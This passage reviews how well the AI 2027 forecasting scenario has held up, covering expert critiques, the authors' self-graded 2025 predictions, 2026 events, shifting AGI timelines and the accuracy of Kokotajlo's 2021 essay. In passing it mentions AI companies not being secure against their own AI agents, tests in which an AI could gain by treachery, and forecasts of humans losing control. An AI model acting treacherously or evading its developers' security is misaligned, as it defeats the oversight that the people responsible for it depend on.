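Max Harms's review for MIRI is the fullest of these judgements, and he cites the process both for and against the scenario. He wrote that the authors "clearly did their homework", but he thought that choosing the most plausible next step each time leads to the planning fallacy, in which people plan a project as if nothing will go wrong. He compared the scenario's dates with forecasts on two public sites, Metaculus and Manifold, where the most likely year for AGI was about 2027 and the median was 2031. Harms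 already expected humans to lose control in about 2028, so his praise shows that the scenario satisfied an expert who agreed with its conclusion, which is easier than persuading one who doesn't.

SE Gyges looked at the reasoning behind the takeoff forecast and called the claim that better coding AIs would greatly speed up research "a wild and optimistic guess". If nobody can predict when a line of research will produce results, as Gyges believes, then more careful work wouldn't have helped.

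Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that progress would slow as AI became more important. He expected start-ups to turn into corporate service providers, customers to use computing power that research needs, and the public to resist. The AI Futures Project replied that the intelligence explosion takes only about a year in its scenario, and that private demonstrations could keep investment coming in for that long. The two sides argued about economics, and neither appealed to how the team had produced the scenario.

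These few people are not a representative group. Among them, those who already expected powerful AI soon were more willing to praise the authors' care, while the sceptics were mostly unmoved by it. The supplements usefully gave critics such as Gyges something specific to attack, but there is little sign that they changed any expert's mind.

### The argument from careful process to trust

Someone who can't judge the forecast directly might still trust it because the team worked carefully. This argument holds only if the team's process removed errors, the remaining errors were small compared with the forecast's uncertainty, and readers can check both claims.

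The hundred reviewers probably removed some errors, but there is no public example of a forecast they corrected. Some mistakes got through. Soon after publication, Harms questioned two predictions that the authors have since marked as wrong or doubtful: the large lead of one American company and China's sudden awakening in mid-2026. Three of Harms's colleagues at MIRI had commented on drafts, and they or others may have raised the same objections without persuading the authors.

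The remaining errors look small or large depending on the comparison. The corrections to the timelines model moved Lifland's median by more than two years, which is small only because the 80% interval spanned more than 13 years. They also nearly halved the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, a large change for a scenario named after that year.

Careful research can also contain much bigger errors. Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's long 2020 report, estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing the computing power it might need with quantities from biology, such as the computation in a human brain. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander wrote that the strangest and hardest parts of the report had held up as well as anyone could hope, but its dates looked much too late. Tom Davidson's 2023 update moved the median from 2053 to 2043, which still seemed late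 to Alexander.

The last premise holds only for some of the work. Readers can rerun the timelines code, and those who did found errors. They can't read the discarded drafts or the reviewers' comments, or see how each game ended, so they have to rely on the team's account of those steps. They can still compare the predictions with events without knowing how the team arrived at them.

### The 2025 predictions

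In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each of 15 numerical predictions a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they were more unsure about what a given amount of computing power can achieve. Depending on how they averaged, reality had moved at 58–66% of the scenario's speed, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a more flattering result, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on pace.

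| Prediction | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

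At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would take 32 months, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 would take 51. Takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

An outside check judged the prediction for the coding test more favorably than the authors did. They had predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, and they called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) credits Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% at the end of September and calls the prediction "remarkably close", only a month late. It also gives 80% for Claude Opus 4.1, which the authors had listed at 74.5%. The two scores probably differ because AI companies also publish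 higher scores from runs in which a model makes several attempts.

The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used for comparison, an even less obvious choice. METR's measurements moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph on the website. Readers who had followed the forecast using that graph could reasonably have judged it wrong.

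Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025, who had run no tabletop exercises, made much the same mistake as the team about SWE-bench Verified. They expected a score of 88% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the companies building AGI by a factor of about two, whereas the team's revenue figure was nearly right. The team and FutureSearch had both researched revenue in some detail, so the research may have helped. However, the survey question covered several companies, while the team's figure covered only one.

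The AI blog Second Thoughts raises a more serious objection to the 65%. The speed-up in AI research from AI was only 17% of what the authors had predicted, by their own estimate. The overall grade came mainly from test scores and data centres, but the rest of the story depends on the speed-up. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, so the whole path started lower.

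Alexander linked to the outside check on his blog but warned against giving the early successes much weight. In the passage copied in Scene Wiki's *AI 2027*, he pointed out that the early predictions mostly extended existing trends, while the later ones depend on a disputed theory of AI improving itself. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* adds that people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about AGI, because they disagree about how much the tests measure. A year of accurate score predictions would therefore not settle the disagreement about AGI.

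### Events in 2026

The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* returned to the grading in August 2026 and called the scenario's early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", "very on-point". Companies were by then selling coding agents on a large scale. Anthropic's Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in February, nine months after its release.

The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, and the authors thought they would probably have heard if that had happened. Some of its details were more accurate. Chinese models seemed to be somewhat more than four months behind the American ones, close to the story's six, and 12% still seemed a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power. The authors doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the security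 level OpenBrain has at that point in the story, because the companies weren't secure against their own AI agents.

The team's largest error was in predicting public concern about AI. In 2025 it had defended a prediction that 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. Climate change had recently scored 1% on the same question. By August 2026 the poll used for the grading showed no progress, although AI seemed much more prominent to the team than it had a year earlier. The team wondered whether it had chosen a poor measure.

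The authors now put the overall pace of progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's. Lifland and Kokotajlo had already added a preliminary figure of 75% to the original post in July. The new range isn't directly comparable with the old 65%, because they had removed some predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores and the late-2025 figures for computing power. Removing the coding test would raise the average, while removing predictions that were mostly on pace would lower it.

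A pace below 100% of the scenario's doesn't mean that every author overestimated the speed of progress. One of them, commenting on *My AI predictions for 2027*, wrote that AI 2027 had been roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he thought there was about an 80% chance that reality would be slower.

Then METR reported on how fast Anthropic was making AI progress. It estimated about twice the historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This matches

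2^0.8 ≈ 1.7,

and the same calculation with METR's outer figures gives about 1.2 and 2.4. They concluded that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

The prediction with the worst grade in February was the one that reality was ahead of in November. This reversal matters because the prediction concerns the mechanism that drives the story through 2027, but it rests on a single estimate about one company, with a wide range.

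### How the authors' forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts, made at different times, for when AGI will arrive. In these forecasts, AGI means an AI that is at least as good as the best human specialists at nearly every kind of mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
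|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Spring 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Soon after the launch, Kokotajlo told Douthat that he now expected events about a year later than in the scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later through 2025. Lifland gave the corrections to the timelines model as one reason, and Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. When newspapers reported the change in January 2026, several exaggerated it by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. The Guardian's headline said that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity.

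The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept to METR's faster trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

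The largest change came on 10 November 2026, after METR's report. All the update's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, even Kokotajlo had given the superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest of the team's, their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues therefore tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in AIs' research judgement in a straight line, for example, gave July or September 2027. They also kept only the model's runs that matched the new estimate, and the median of those runs was February 2027. That figure deserves less weight because it comes from the rare runs of a model that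 had just failed a test.

Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but he became uncomfortable with his position. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Many people with later forecasts accept that this automation may come soon, but think AI will then need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. He also suspects that extra computing power for experiments caused some of the acceleration. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists many other sceptics, along with people who had moved their forecasts earlier.

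Tadepalli's first objection is a good reason to be less sure about AGI in 2027 than about a superhuman AI researcher. Roose made the same objection to the takeoff forecast in April 2025, and nothing since then has settled it.

The authors have published their changes of mind in both directions, often with reasons, which is better evidence of good faith than a list of reviewers. But in less than two years, the dates Kokotajlo forecast became about three years later and then moved most of the way back, so no single median of his deserves much confidence.

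The record also makes it harder to argue that the research improved Kokotajlo's forecast. His median estimate for AGI had been 2027 since December 2022, before the project existed. He later moved it to 2028, mainly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's work on the timelines forecast. If AGI arrives in 2027, his original estimate will have been more accurate than the one he reached with the help of the research.

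### The accuracy of "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 essay alone, without games, models of his own or a professional writer. When he reviewed it with Clara Collier for Asterisk in 2026, she called his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

He had expected companies to spend more than $100 million on training a model in 2023 and to earn it back that year, and Collier counted both as correct. For 2025, he had predicted that companies would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before answering. He described models that write "notes to self", which people now call chain of thought, and groups of models that check one another's work. He foresaw American restrictions on chip sales to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He also expected safety researchers to build situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, and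 people to argue about what the results meant, as often happened in 2025.

Besides the failed predictions about propaganda, he expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse, partly because new factories took longer to build than he had thought. He also expected that no company would train a substantially bigger model that year, but some companies did. He was right that AI agents would arrive in about 2025. However, the essay has companies training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, when they actually used specially built exercises in coding, mathematics and web research.

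Kokotajlo was grading his own essay with an admiring interviewer, which isn't an independent test, though Collier did press him on the chips. Luck may also have played a part, and Kokotajlo thought it had helped him get the exact years right. People only started to study the essay closely once it had begun to come true. Many others wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and nobody reviews the essays that failed. Kokotajlo's essay may also have been less daring than it looks now, since he remembers people at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him at the time that it seemed about right.

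Collier asked him how much the essay's record should raise her trust in his later work. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. That seems right for AI 2027's chapters up to the end of 2026, which required the same skill as the essay. The record is much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because the essay stops before one begins.

### What the later steps can take credit for

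It is hard to credit AI 2027's accuracy so far to its larger process, because the earlier essay also did fairly well. Both works have the same lead author and were drafted one period at a time, which may be enough to explain how well they did. No version of AI 2027 made without the exercises, the supplements or the reviewers has been published for comparison. Kulveit's bet will compare the two works in 2028, but it can't separate the effect of the process from the effect of the later forecast being harder.

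Some steps in the process could hardly have affected how accurate the scenario has been so far. The games started in April 2027 of the story, so the period they explored hasn't arrived yet. Alexander's rewrite may have changed which events readers remember, but it probably didn't change the numbers that the authors graded.

The research has a better claim to having made the scenario more credible. The predictions about computing power came straight from Dean's work, and they were mostly on pace in 2025. The research also made the scenario easier to grade. Kokotajlo told Collier that his old predictions about chip factories weren't quantitative enough for anyone to judge how wrong they were. AI 2027 gave numbers, so even where it was wrong, the authors could estimate how far reality lagged behind the story and adjust their forecasts.

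The team could learn more about the other steps by publishing the practice scenario and Lifland's draft from early 2024, then grading both against what happened in 2025 and 2026. If the early drafts did about as well as the final version, the later work added little accuracy for those years. If they did much worse, the improvement could have come from the research and the reviewers' comments, or just from seeing another year of AI progress.
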